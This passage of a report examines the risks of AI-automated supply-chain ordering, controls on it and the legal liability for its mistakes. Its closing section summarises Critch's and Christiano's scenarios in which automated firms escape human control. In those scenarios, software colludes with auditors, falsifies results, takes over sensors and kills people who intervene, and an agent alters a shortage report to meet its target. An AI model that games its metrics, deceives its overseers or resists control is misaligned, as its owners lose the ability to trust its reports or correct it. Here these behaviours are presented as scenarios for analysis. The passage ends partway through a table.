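A second supplier protects a buyer only if the two don't fail together. Suppose two suppliers each fail to deliver 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail at the same time 0.25% of the time. Now suppose that two of those five percentage points come from a fault in planning software that both suppliers use. Each supplier is as reliable as before, but both now fail at the same time about 2.1% of the time, more than eight times as often.

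Suppliers that use the same software can fail together, which engineers call common-cause failure. Adding more suppliers does little to prevent it. If failures were independent, a third supplier would reduce the chance of losing all of them to about 0.01%. If the third supplier uses the same software as the others, the chance stays at about 2%.

Links fail independently in Elliott and colleagues' model, but the model can also show the effect of a common fault that weakens many links at once. Suppose x, the probability that a link works, is normally 0.90, and a software fault disables one in ten of the working links. That lowers x to 0.81, and the share of firms that can produce in a ten-tier network falls from 97% to 57%.

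The model does not account for stock, though, so this calculation fits a long outage better than a short one. The pump maker's safety stock of 78 repair kits covers about five and a half days of sales, so a one-day failure of its supplier's software would hardly affect it.

Better forecasting can unintentionally reduce this protection. If new software halves the forecast error, the formula halves the safety stock to 39 kits. The firm is just as likely to get through an ordinary period without a shortage, but 39 kits last less than three days if deliveries stop. A firm could set a separate minimum stock for outages, which would offset some of the savings from better forecasting.

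### Three recent outages

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days. This was a common-cause failure, since airlines, hospitals and shops with no business connection all stopped on the same morning. The update had nothing to do with ordering, so the case is only indirect evidence about automated supply chains.

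In November 2024, a ransomware attack disabled services that Blue Yonder runs for its supply chain customers. The attack disrupted warehouse systems at the British grocer Morrisons, and Starbucks managers had to record their staff's hours by hand. Selling to several of these customers would not have protected a supplier, because they all relied on Blue Yonder. The damage was limited, partly because the firms still had people and backup procedures. An automated firm that no longer employed planners would find it harder to return to manual work.

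Jaguar Land Rover had a much longer stoppage. The carmaker shut down its computer systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025 and stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that this cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Many were suppliers whose own computers still worked but who had lost a large customer. Elliott and colleagues' basic model would miss most of this damage because it only includes failures that spread from suppliers to customers. A second source of steel doesn't protect a small parts maker if the firm that buys its parts has shut down.

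In all three cases, software stopped working and people noticed quickly. Software that keeps running but makes bad decisions can be harder to detect. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes an example at the trading firm Knight Capital. In August 2012, a technician forgot to copy new code to a server, and the system stopped recording which orders it had completed, so it kept placing them again. The firm lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

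A planning system could make the same mistake with bearings. Suppose it orders 250 but fails to record the order. Each night it finds no order on file and places another. If bearings cost $10 each, every order is worth $2,500, so a limit of $5,000 per order wouldn't stop any of them. By the time the first delivery arrives three weeks later, the firm has ordered 5,250 bearings. A limit on total orders would catch this much sooner than a limit on each one.

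### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Bad decisions spread more widely if many firms' software makes the same ones. When ten pump makers overestimate demand in different weeks, their bearing supplier hardly notices. If all ten overestimate it in the same week, the supplier may hire staff and buy steel for sales that never happen. Firms might prevent this by using different language models, but only if the models err in different ways.

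Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Firms that buy models from different companies may therefore still face the same mistakes.

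Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because two students working independently might well choose the same tempting wrong answer on a well-designed exam. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that estimates of excess agreement can "virtually disappear" depending on which baseline, models and questions a researcher chooses.

In a newer study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and accounted for how tempting each wrong answer was. For each pair of models, they estimated chance agreement from how often the other 36 agreed on a wrong answer, then scored the excess from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum possible). They measured how alike two models' writing was by compressing their answers together, since texts with shared patterns take up less space. The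 excess averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for the least alike. Whether the answers had similar meanings made almost no difference.

These results suggest that models do share errors, but less often than the raw percentages indicate. A firm could probably reduce shared errors somewhat by choosing an unusual model. However, Tieman and Markou compared only pairs of models and didn't test whether a mix of different models makes a whole system more reliable.

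A planning system's work is more like forecasting than taking a multiple-choice exam. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but these come from earlier research, so the gap may partly reflect different questions.

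Copies of the same model give even less variety. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents running on one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, because their errors had an average correlation of about 0.68.

That correlation would matter a great deal to a shared supplier. Suppose ten firms each forecast their need for bearings with a typical error of 20. If the errors are independent, many cancel out and the total is typically off by about 63. With a correlation of 0.68, it is typically off by about 169, close to the 200 that would result if all ten firms made the same error. The 0.68 comes from yes-or-no questions, so the effect on real demand forecasts could be smaller or larger. Firms with conventional software also make some errors together, for example when a recession starts.

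Taking a vote among several models doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but wrong answers sometimes outvoted the right one. Models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A purchasing department that polls several models may therefore become more confident in its orders without improving them much.

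### When every program works as designed

Firms can also get bad results from software that has no faults. Chiodo and Müller use the term "algorithmic collision" for harmful interactions between programs, especially programs that operate without information about each other.

A simple example involves two booksellers on Amazon in 2011. Each seller's program reset its price once a day. One charged 0.9963 times the other's price, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.270589 times its rival's price, perhaps because the seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the rival's copy if a customer ordered one. Together the two rules raised the price by about 27% a day, and the book reached $23,698,655.93. At that rate, a $20 book passes $20 million within two months. Neither rule would have caused this increase if the other seller had kept a fixed price.

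The 2010 flash crash happened much faster. On 6 May, the main US share indices fell by about 9% and recovered almost completely within 36 minutes. Chiodo and Müller trace the crash partly to a trader who placed large orders he meant to cancel, which automated trading programs treated as a real movement in the market. US regulators put more weight on a program that was selling futures contracts for a large investor. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs began trading the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the investor's program sell faster.

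A similar loop could develop between programs that order parts. Suppose a supplier makes just enough repair kits for its customers' normal sales, and its software quotes a lead time by dividing the backlog by weekly output. A breakdown puts it one week behind, so the quote rises from three weeks to four. Each customer's planning system then orders enough stock to cover the extra week. For the pump maker, that means about 109 more kits than usual, 100 for the week's sales and 9 for safety stock. If all the other customers do the same, the backlog grows by slightly more than another week's output. The supplier quotes five weeks, and the customers order extra again.

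After ten rounds, the quoted lead time is more than 14 weeks, although plumbers are still buying 100 kits a week. The supplier's program has quoted accurately for its backlog, and the customers' program has ordered correctly for that quote. A person, or software with access to both figures, could detect the problem by comparing the orders with actual sales.

Collisions can happen even between firms that don't trade with each other. Chiodo and Müller imagine electricity companies that each switch on their customers' machines when demand is low. If they all choose 2am, demand jumps and could cause a blackout. Factories that schedule their furnaces for the hour when electricity is cheapest could do the same.

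### How far supply resembles trading

Physical supply chains give people more time to react than a stock exchange does. The pump maker's software can order 5,000 unwanted bearings in three weeks, but the supplier still has to make and ship them. Someone who notices the mistake in the first week can cancel most of the orders, perhaps for a fee. Knight Capital stopped its faulty trading after 45 minutes, but the trades it had made by then were already complete.

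Lead times, however, delay goods but not messages. In the repair kit example, each round takes a week only because the customers order on Mondays. If they ordered every working day and the supplier updated its quote each evening, the same ten rounds would take two weeks, and the first late kit might not have arrived by then. A firm that automates its ordering to react faster can therefore have less time to notice a loop.

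Supply chains are less likely than stock markets to fail within hours, but they also take longer to recover. Share prices can rebound in minutes because a trade changes only who owns the shares. A foundry that has cast 5,000 unwanted pump housings has already used the metal, energy and machine time, and may have delayed another customer's order. If a supplier goes bankrupt during a shutdown, it won't be there to fill orders when they resume.

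Chiodo and Müller propose automatic shut-offs for programs that suddenly act much faster or on a much larger scale than usual. They suggest that a limit of $1 million in trades per minute could have saved Knight Capital, which was trading about $29 million a minute. Shut-offs work less well for factories. A trading firm that stops trading usually just misses some profit, but a factory that stops ordering runs out of parts. If many firms' shut-offs tripped on the same day, their suppliers would lose all their customers at once, as some did when Jaguar Land Rover closed. A safer shut-off would keep ordering last week's quantity and hold back only the unusual part of an order until someone had reviewed it.

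One argument in the same early concept paper overstates the danger for supply chains. The paper points out that the number of possible interactions grows with the square of the number of programs, so 20 programs can form 190 pairs. But most firms trade with only a small fraction of the others, so doubling the number of automated pump makers would probably not quadruple the number of harmful pairs unless they all dealt with the same few suppliers.

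### Could automation make networks sturdier?

One argument for automation is that it could help firms react faster to shocks. According to Elliott and colleagues, evidence from natural disasters suggests that firms can't adjust their supply relationships for several quarters. In their model, a shock causes the most damage during this period. If software cut the delay from nine months to one, a collapse might last weeks instead of most of a year.

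Automation could also lower the link reliability below which production suddenly collapses. A buyer that needs two customised inputs and has three approved suppliers for each can tolerate links that work only 65% of the time. Most firms don't approve a third supplier because the search, contract and paperwork cost too much. An AI agent could do much of that work cheaply, although somebody would still have to test the parts. Software that checks which suppliers can deliver before it places an order would also make customised parts a little more like off-the-shelf goods, for which the model shows no such collapse.

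Both benefits are plausible, but they depend on firms choosing different backups and using different software. A third supplier adds little protection if it buys its castings from the same foundry as the other two, or if ten buyers all have it as their backup. Faster switching would also speed up the rush to a shared backup.

Shared software can make each supplier more reliable while raising the risk that several fail at once. Suppose two suppliers each fail 5% of the time for independent reasons, so both are down together 0.25% of the time. They then install the same planning software. It prevents most of their individual mistakes, which now cause failures only 1% of the time, but the software fails another 1% of the time and stops both suppliers when it does. Each supplier now fails about 2% of the time, which appears as a large improvement in reports on supplier performance. But the buyer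 loses both suppliers about 1% of the time, four times as often as before.

Whether the buyer is worse off depends on how long the failures last. If the software is usually back within a day, a week's stock covers nearly all of the joint failures, and the buyer is better off. If an attack keeps the software offline for five weeks, few firms have enough stock to last that long. Automation seems likely to make small, separate interruptions rarer and simultaneous stoppages at many firms more common. Buyers would see the first effect in their delivery records long before the second, which would not show up until a joint outage occurred.

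A firm that buys motors from two suppliers can ask each one which planning software, hosting company and language model it uses. The answers may be incomplete, since suppliers often don't know what their own vendors depend on. But if both name the same product, the buyer knows it has less protection than two suppliers would normally provide, and it can stock more motors or look for a third supplier that uses a different system.

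## How people oversee automated ordering, and who answers for mistakes

A firm needs controls inside its planning system, and people with enough time to use them, to stop its software from placing bad orders. Asking suppliers about their software can reduce the risk of a joint outage, but it doesn't prevent the firm's own ordering mistakes. If a bad order still gets through, the firm is usually legally bound by it.

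### What each control catches

A limit on the size of each order catches errors like a misplaced decimal point that turns 250 bearings into 2,500. It doesn't catch errors spread across many normal-sized orders, as when the program in the earlier example reordered 250 bearings every night. A limit of 600 bearings on order at any time would stop that program on the third night. Budget caps also made AI agents more consistent in the Beer Game. But upper limits don't catch orders that are too small, which can leave a pump maker unable to finish a pump because it has run out of a $10 bearing.

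A list of approved suppliers keeps an agent from buying from a firm that has closed, never existed or makes parts nobody has tested. It doesn't help when an approved supplier overcharges or someone impersonates one. Sellers may also mislead a buying agent about their stock or prices elsewhere. The general defence is to treat their messages as claims to check rather than instructions to follow. Bank details and price limits should come from the buyer's own records, and an agent that reads outside messages shouldn't be able to change them.

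Requiring approval only above a threshold also leaves a gap. The $5,000 guardrail holds back the order for 346 repair kits ($6,920), but two orders for 173 kits ($3,460 each) would both pass. An agent might split orders because small ones arrive sooner, without intending to evade the rule. Applying the limit to the week's total orders to each supplier closes most of this gap.

Delaying orders before they go out costs little for most parts. If the pump maker held its kit orders for two days, its safety stock would rise from 78 kits to about 81, which would cost roughly $11 a year. But if the buyer doesn't review the list during the delay, a wrong order still goes out, just two days later. A program could recalculate each order from fresh data before sending it, which would catch a temporary fault in the data but not a permanent one.

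In a staged release, a firm uses new software for a few parts first and extends it to more as results come in. This reveals common faults before they do much damage. It usually misses rare ones, since a trial of 1,000 orders has only about a 10% chance of including a fault that affects one order in 10,000. A trial at one firm also can't show what will happen once its competitors run the same software.

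Logs help a firm find every order that the same fault affected and prove what its software did, though they don't prevent mistakes. A useful log records the stock figures, forecast, supplier messages and software version behind each order. An AI agent's explanation is a weaker record, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it chose the quantity. Gieger and Metzger also recommend limiting agents' permissions at least as strictly as employees'.

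Firms also need a way to keep ordering when the software is down. A distributor that places 20,000 orders a day can't go back to paper, because at three minutes an order it would need 125 people working eight-hour days. A cruder but more realistic fallback is to repeat last week's orders for standard parts, using a list kept outside the planning system, while the firm's few planners work on the parts that could stop production. The firm should test this in advance, for example by planning one product group by hand for a week every few months. The test would show whether the list is up to date, whether suppliers still take orders by phone and whether anyone remembers how to do the calculations.

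### How much people can review

Suppose the distributor's software flags 1% of its 20,000 daily orders for review, and each review takes five minutes. The 200 flagged orders then take almost 17 hours a day, which is full-time work for two or three people. A large distributor can afford to employ them. But if a port closes and the software flags 20% of orders, review takes 333 hours a day, the work of more than 40 people. The firm then has to delay urgent orders or approve them after only a glance.

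Reviewers also miss errors on quiet days. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 orders are wrong, and the software flags 16 of them along with 184 correct orders. A reviewer who approved every flagged order unread would be right 92% of the time. If reviewers recognise 70% of the wrong orders they see, they stop about 11 of the 20, and the other 9 go out.

People tend to rely too much on a computer that is usually right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some students also had a computer that warned them of events and recommended actions. When the computer failed to warn of an event, those students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended something wrong, they followed it about 65% of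 the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

Professional buyers have more time than the students in the simulator and know their products, but they may have to open three other screens to find the correct information, which the students had in front of them. A firm could reduce the problem by showing reviewers the stock and recent sales before the recommended quantity. It could also measure the problem by adding fake mistakes to the queue, blocking them from going out, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

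### When planners should overrule the software

A reviewer who changes an order can also make it worse. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies whose planners could adjust the software's forecasts. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Planners who raised a forecast were much less likely to improve it than those who lowered it, which suggests that they were too optimistic.

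A likely reason is that planners make large changes when they have information the software lacks, such as the date of a promotion. Small changes may be mostly tinkering. The study wasn't an experiment, though, so it can't show how the same planners would have done under different rules.

In a field experiment published in 2020, Kesavan and Kushwaha tested whether merchants at a car parts retailer should be able to override the software's stocking decisions. Overrides reduced profitability by about 6% overall. They helped with products whose sales were still growing but hurt with older ones, probably because past sales are a better guide to demand for mature products than for new ones.

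People may also override software because it has the wrong objective. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues studied 19,417 item-store combinations in a supermarket chain and found that managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quiet ones. The software ignored the cost of unpacking goods and filling shelves, which managers had to handle, so the researchers used the managers' changes to improve the software's recommended orders.

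These results are a reason not to follow Amazon in discouraging all overrides. A firm could ignore planners' small changes to forecasts for mature products and let them make large ones if they give a reason. It should also record how each override turned out. If planners keep making the same correction and it works, the firm should probably add it to the software as a rule.

### Matching the control to the decision

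Strict approval can remove most of the benefit of automation. At one minute per order, the distributor would need about 42 reviewers to read all 20,000 orders. Urgent orders would wait overnight, and people who approve hundreds of orders a day would probably stop reading them properly.

A common proposal is that firms reserve human approval for decisions that are large and hard to reverse. Deloitte, the consultancy, describes AI agents that carry out preapproved responses to a disruption, such as changing the order of production, while people decide on expensive freight and unfamiliar risks, but it gives no measured results. Changing the order of production can also be hard to reverse, since workers may already have set up the machines.

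A simple calculation can show which orders are worth reviewing. Suppose one order in 1,000 is wrong and a five-minute review costs $5 in wages:

| Order | Price | Loss if the order is wrong | Average loss without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolts, returnable for a 15% fee | $200 | $30 | $0.03 |
| Steel bar, returnable for a 10% fee | $30,000 | $3,000 | $3 |
| Custom castings, not returnable | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8 |

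Only the castings are worth reviewing, although the steel costs almost four times as much. Even if the reviewer catches only 70% of mistakes, reviewing the castings still saves $5.60 on average. A guardrail based on price alone would make people review the steel as well, so it would be better to base it on the cost the firm can't recover.

An order can also become harder to reverse over time. The pump maker can cancel the castings at little cost until the foundry pours the metal. If the foundry agrees to free cancellation for two days, the software can place the order at once and a person can review it during those two days without delaying it.

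The calculation treats mistakes as independent, but one fault can affect every order for bolts in the same week. It also leaves out the cost of ordering too little and the effect of many customers canceling at once. One customer may be able to cancel an order cheaply, but if all of a foundry's customers cancel in the same week, the foundry may go bankrupt.

### When a mistaken order is binding

In the United States, a firm generally can't escape a contract just because no person approved it. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that covers such contracts. Under Massachusetts's version of the rule, the Legislature's *Section 14*, two firms' programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms.

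The Act also attributes a program's order to the firm that uses the program. The drafters' comments give the example of a computer that orders goods automatically in response to inventory data, much as planning systems do today. According to the comments, the firm's intention to make a contract comes from how it programs and uses the machine.

The Act's special rule for mistakes mainly protects people. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a seller's website can undo the order if the site gave no chance to correct it and the person reports the error promptly, hasn't benefited from the goods and takes reasonable steps to return them. A firm whose own software makes the mistake has no such right and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake, unless the two firms had agreed on a way to detect errors. For example, if an order for 100 bearings becomes 1,000 in transmission and the seller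 skipped an agreed check that would have caught the change, a buyer that followed the agreed procedure can refuse the altered order.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations' trade law commission, has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting with similar basic rules. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes an automated action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. UNCITRAL treats the software as a tool without a will or legal personality, so the software can't be responsible.

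The Model Law has no force until a country adopts it. The UN General Assembly recommended it in December 2024, and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a project to help Commonwealth countries adopt it along with other recent UNCITRAL texts.

An optional article prevents the other party from relying on a system's action if the firm that used the system couldn't reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew or should have known that the firm didn't expect it. A supplier that normally gets one order for 250 bearings a month should probably suspect an error when the same order arrives every night. An order for 650 bearings caused by a faulty forecast is different because the supplier may reasonably think that the pump maker is selling more pumps.

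### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how a court may treat a mistake in a trade between two programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the buy and sell offers on its market, so those offers stopped. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed its software to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, when it had too little price data. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins.

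Software at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay borrowed ether, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. In 13 trades, the customers paid about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2, which had sold the ether, sued it for breach of contract.

B2C2 won. A contract can be invalid if one side knew that the other was mistaken about its terms, but a program can't know anything, so the majority of judges looked at the programmer. They asked whether he wrote the program knowing that only a mistaken party would accept such a price, and intending to take advantage of that. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. The appeal court accepted the trial judge's finding that the programmer chose the price mainly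 to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

The majority also found that the customers hadn't been mistaken about the terms. Their programs had worked as designed, and the customers' only mistake was assuming that the exchange would work properly. A firm whose software orders too many bearings because of a faulty forecast is in a similar position, since the order is for exactly the quantity the software calculated. Under this reasoning, the firm would probably have to pay.

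One judge dissented. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that he would have let a court set aside a contract when a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would see that something had gone fundamentally wrong. The dissent seems easier to apply to AI agents. The majority's test was designed for programs that always give the same output for the same input, so the programmer's intentions were a useful guide, but a language model may offer a price that no programmer considered. Under the dissent's approach, however, firms would be less sure which automated contracts they could rely on.

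### Limits agreed between firms

Trading partners can settle much of this in advance. Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Christian Twigg-Flesner have drafted the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* for the European Law Institute, in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The current draft dates from May 2026, and the institute has not yet approved it.

Firms can agree on terms that list which automated systems each may use or set technical requirements for them. They can also agree on parameters, such as a maximum quantity, with each firm promising to configure its software to match. The terms can define what counts as an unexpected outcome and what happens after one. In one version, a firm is bound by an unexpected order unless it promptly notifies the other party.

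The choice of definition can determine who pays. Suppose the pump maker and its bearing supplier agree on a maximum of 400 bearings per order. An order for 650 exceeds the limit, so the pump maker can reject it under a definition based on agreed parameters. The nightly orders for 250 don't, so the pump maker would have to pay for them unless the contract also limits the total. A definition based on reasonable expectations would probably cover both cases, but the firms might go to court over what was reasonable.

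Another version of the terms lets a firm choose whether to accept or reject an unexpected order, which creates a temptation to exploit price changes. If bearing prices rise after the mistake, the pump maker can keep the cheap bearings, and if prices fall, it can send them back. Requiring prompt notice limits this, but the supplier may still want a cancellation fee. The buyer also needs other controls to notice mistakes in time to report them promptly.

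### Who pays for the damage

The company to which an order is attributed does not necessarily bear the final loss. A pump maker that has to pay for unwanted bearings may try to recover the money from its software vendor, but vendor contracts often cap such claims. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in 2025 a Georgia judge let most of its claims go ahead.

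Product liability law usually doesn't cover purely financial losses from ordering mistakes. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury and for damage to private property, but a firm can't use it to recover the cost of 5,000 surplus bearings. US courts also generally leave financial losses from a defective product to contract law.

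Different rules apply if an ordering decision makes a product dangerous. Suppose the planning system replaces a pump seal with a cheaper one that fails and scalds a customer. The pump maker is liable for the defective pump as its manufacturer, whether a person or software chose the seal. This is a good reason to let software substitute only parts that an engineer has already approved.

Firms are also responsible for what their software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The amount was small, and a tribunal might expect a business customer to check such information, but a pump maker could face a similar claim if its software agent promised a delivery date that the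 firm then missed.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements, including human oversight and logging, for systems it classes as high-risk. It lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Ordinary purchasing and production scheduling aren't on the list, so software that orders bearings or schedules jobs on a lathe is normally outside these rules.

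The high-risk list includes some related systems, such as software that assigns work to people based on their behaviour or personal traits and software that monitors their performance. A scheduler that gives the night shift to the operators it rates as fastest could therefore be high-risk, but one that only schedules machines is not. The list also includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. AI used as a safety component of a machine may fall under separate provisions.

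Even these systems don't have to meet the high-risk duties yet. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start in August 2028.

Other parts of the Act matter more to buyers now. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but these duties usually don't apply to a pump maker that only uses such a model. The Act also set August 2026 as the start date for a rule that AI systems must be designed to tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule would apply to an agent that emails a supplier's sales staff, but not to one that deals only with another program.

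### What one firm can't see

All these controls and contracts cover only a firm's own dealings. The pump maker sees its orders and the supplier's quotes and shipping notices, but it usually can't tell whether a person or an agent wrote a quote, what the agent's instructions were, or which other customers are ordering more. In the earlier example, a supplier's quoted lead time rose from 3 weeks to 14, but nothing would look wrong in any one firm's log.

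Firms can't simply pool order and sales data to spot such problems, because competitors who exchange purchasing plans can break competition law. A neutral body could collect the data and publish only totals, but it would have to persuade enough firms to take part.

Shared incident reports would reveal a different kind of problem. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA. If one firm found that its planning system ordered the same parts twice, a similar programme could warn the system's other customers. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems or the most powerful general-purpose models. But a serious incident means harm such as a death or major property damage, so most ordering mistakes wouldn't count. Firms might also hesitate to report voluntarily if the reports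 could help a supplier sue them, and nobody would report the lead-time problem until someone had recognised it.

Stress tests could reveal such weaknesses before they cause damage. Bank regulators ask many banks how they would cope with the same imagined recession. In a similar test, manufacturers could estimate how long they could operate if one widely used planning system were offline for five weeks. Their answers might show that forty of them plan to use the same backup supplier. Bank regulators can require banks to answer, but nobody has comparable authority over pump makers. Stress tests would be easier to start in industries that governments already supervise closely, such as drug manufacturing.

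Proof of an agent's identity would solve a narrower problem. A digital certificate could show that an agent acts for the pump maker and may spend up to $5,000 per order, so a supplier's software could reject an impostor or an order for $50,000. It might also help in a dispute, because a supplier that accepted an order above the stated limit could hardly claim it had no reason to suspect a mistake. But the certificate wouldn't show whether an order within the limit made sense, or whether forty other agents were sending the supplier the same order that morning.

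## Whether a network of automated firms could escape human control

When a planning system goes wrong today, people can still step in. The pump maker can switch its software off and order bearings by phone, at some cost. Some researchers worry about a later stage, when so much of the economy runs through automated firms that switching them off would do too much harm. Nobody has observed this, so the case that it could happen rests on stories and arguments, and some of their steps have much more support than others.

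### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario that begins with software for managers. The software can do nearly all of a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate and deliver fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. The first of these firms work in materials, property, construction and utilities, or run factories whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls the network a production web once it can operate without any input from firms outside it.

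Robots and software then replace most of the remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages. The firms sell people excellent goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do any harm. But they keep expanding and eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

The story depends on five premises:

1. Competition rewards firms that automate their decisions.
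2. Automated firms come to trade mostly with each other.
3. Regulators can't follow what these firms are doing.
4. The objectives the firms' software actually pursues drift away from human interests.
5. By the time people agree to stop the firms, stopping them costs too much.

Critch retells the story with different details. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In one, the firms abandon banks because banks are too slow, and in another the banks automate and keep up. The ending stays the same because competition favours faster production no matter which firm takes each step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and that person usually rejoins them.

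Suppose the pump maker requires a person to approve every order, which makes its pumps 2% more expensive and adds three days to delivery. Some customers switch to a rival that doesn't require approval, and the bearing supplier sells to the rival instead. The pump maker shrinks, and the industry ends up slightly more automated than before. This is why Critch thinks correcting one firm, or one firm's software, is not enough.

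A rule that binds every pump maker would work better, because the rival would lose its advantage. Factories follow safety rules for boilers even though ignoring them would be cheaper. Critch agrees that people can change the process itself, and suggests reducing competitive pressure as well as giving each system better goals. But in one of his scenarios, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated firms, and stricter countries either copy them or lose importance. The argument that the network could escape control is therefore strongest for goods that firms can make anywhere and ship cheaply.

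### Christiano's story

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people want, published a similar story in April 2021. In his version, machine learning runs factories, warehouses and construction sites, and designs new ones. Eventually, the automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories. People can no longer evaluate a factory's design, so they judge the factory by its results, such as whether customers like the products and whether the owners get paid.

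This causes some early scandals. One factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and reports an excellent quarter that its revenue doesn't support. People respond by penalising the software whenever they later discover a fraud, and by adding cameras, sensors and auditors who check the other auditors. This works for years. But people are training the machines to make sure nobody reports a problem, which is different from making sure there are none. Eventually the machines take control of the sensors and records, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

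The pump maker could face a small version of this. If it rewards an AI agent for having no shortages on the monthly report, the agent can get the same score by ordering enough bearings or by altering the report. A manager can catch an altered report by checking the shelf, but that becomes harder when the shelf is in an automated warehouse and another program counts the parts.

In Christiano's story, which he didn't offer as a forecast, the technical problem is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently than he expected, and the outcome is still worse than he expected.

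The two stories have much of their setting in common, but the failures have different causes. In Christiano's story, the machines pursue the wrong goal, so the failure wouldn't happen if each machine did what its owner wanted. In Critch's, the firms' software follows its instructions fairly well, but the owners instruct it to keep up with rivals, and the harm comes from how the firms interact. Christiano would therefore put more effort into the goals of individual systems, and Critch into ways for firms and countries to make agreements.

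### Why would firms stop serving their owners?

In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano asked why a firm would maximise production if its software did what its shareholders wanted. Such a firm would also automate, trade quickly and invest heavily. But it would still pay its shareholders, and its automated chief executive would warn the board if the firm was heading for disaster.

Critch answered that the outcome is a bargaining failure. At first, the software regularly checks its plans with the board. The checks slow the firm down, so the board tells the software to act without them, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all firms kept the checks, but the boards fail to agree on this, partly because competition law restricts such deals.

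Suppose two pump makers each earn $10 million a year while their boards review the software's plans every month. If one drops the reviews, it earns $12 million and its rival earns $6 million. If both drop them, each earns $8 million, because nobody catches some of the mistakes. Each company therefore earns more by dropping the reviews, whatever its rival does, but both earn less when both drop them than when both keep them.

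The owners in the example lose $2 million each, but they still get $8 million. Critch's answer doesn't explain why owners would end up with nothing, because a bargaining failure only explains why they get less than they could have. Christiano similarly said that software that keeps a board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard case of misalignment.

Critch's further argument was that firms which only want to acquire more resources will outcompete those that also spend on human purposes. Christiano replied that this would happen very slowly. Suppose that the economy as a whole reinvests 99% of its income, and that everyone earns the same return. The table shows what happens to owners who reinvest less by the time the economy has grown 10,000 times larger:

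| Share of income that owners reinvest | Growth in their wealth | Their share of all wealth, compared with the start |
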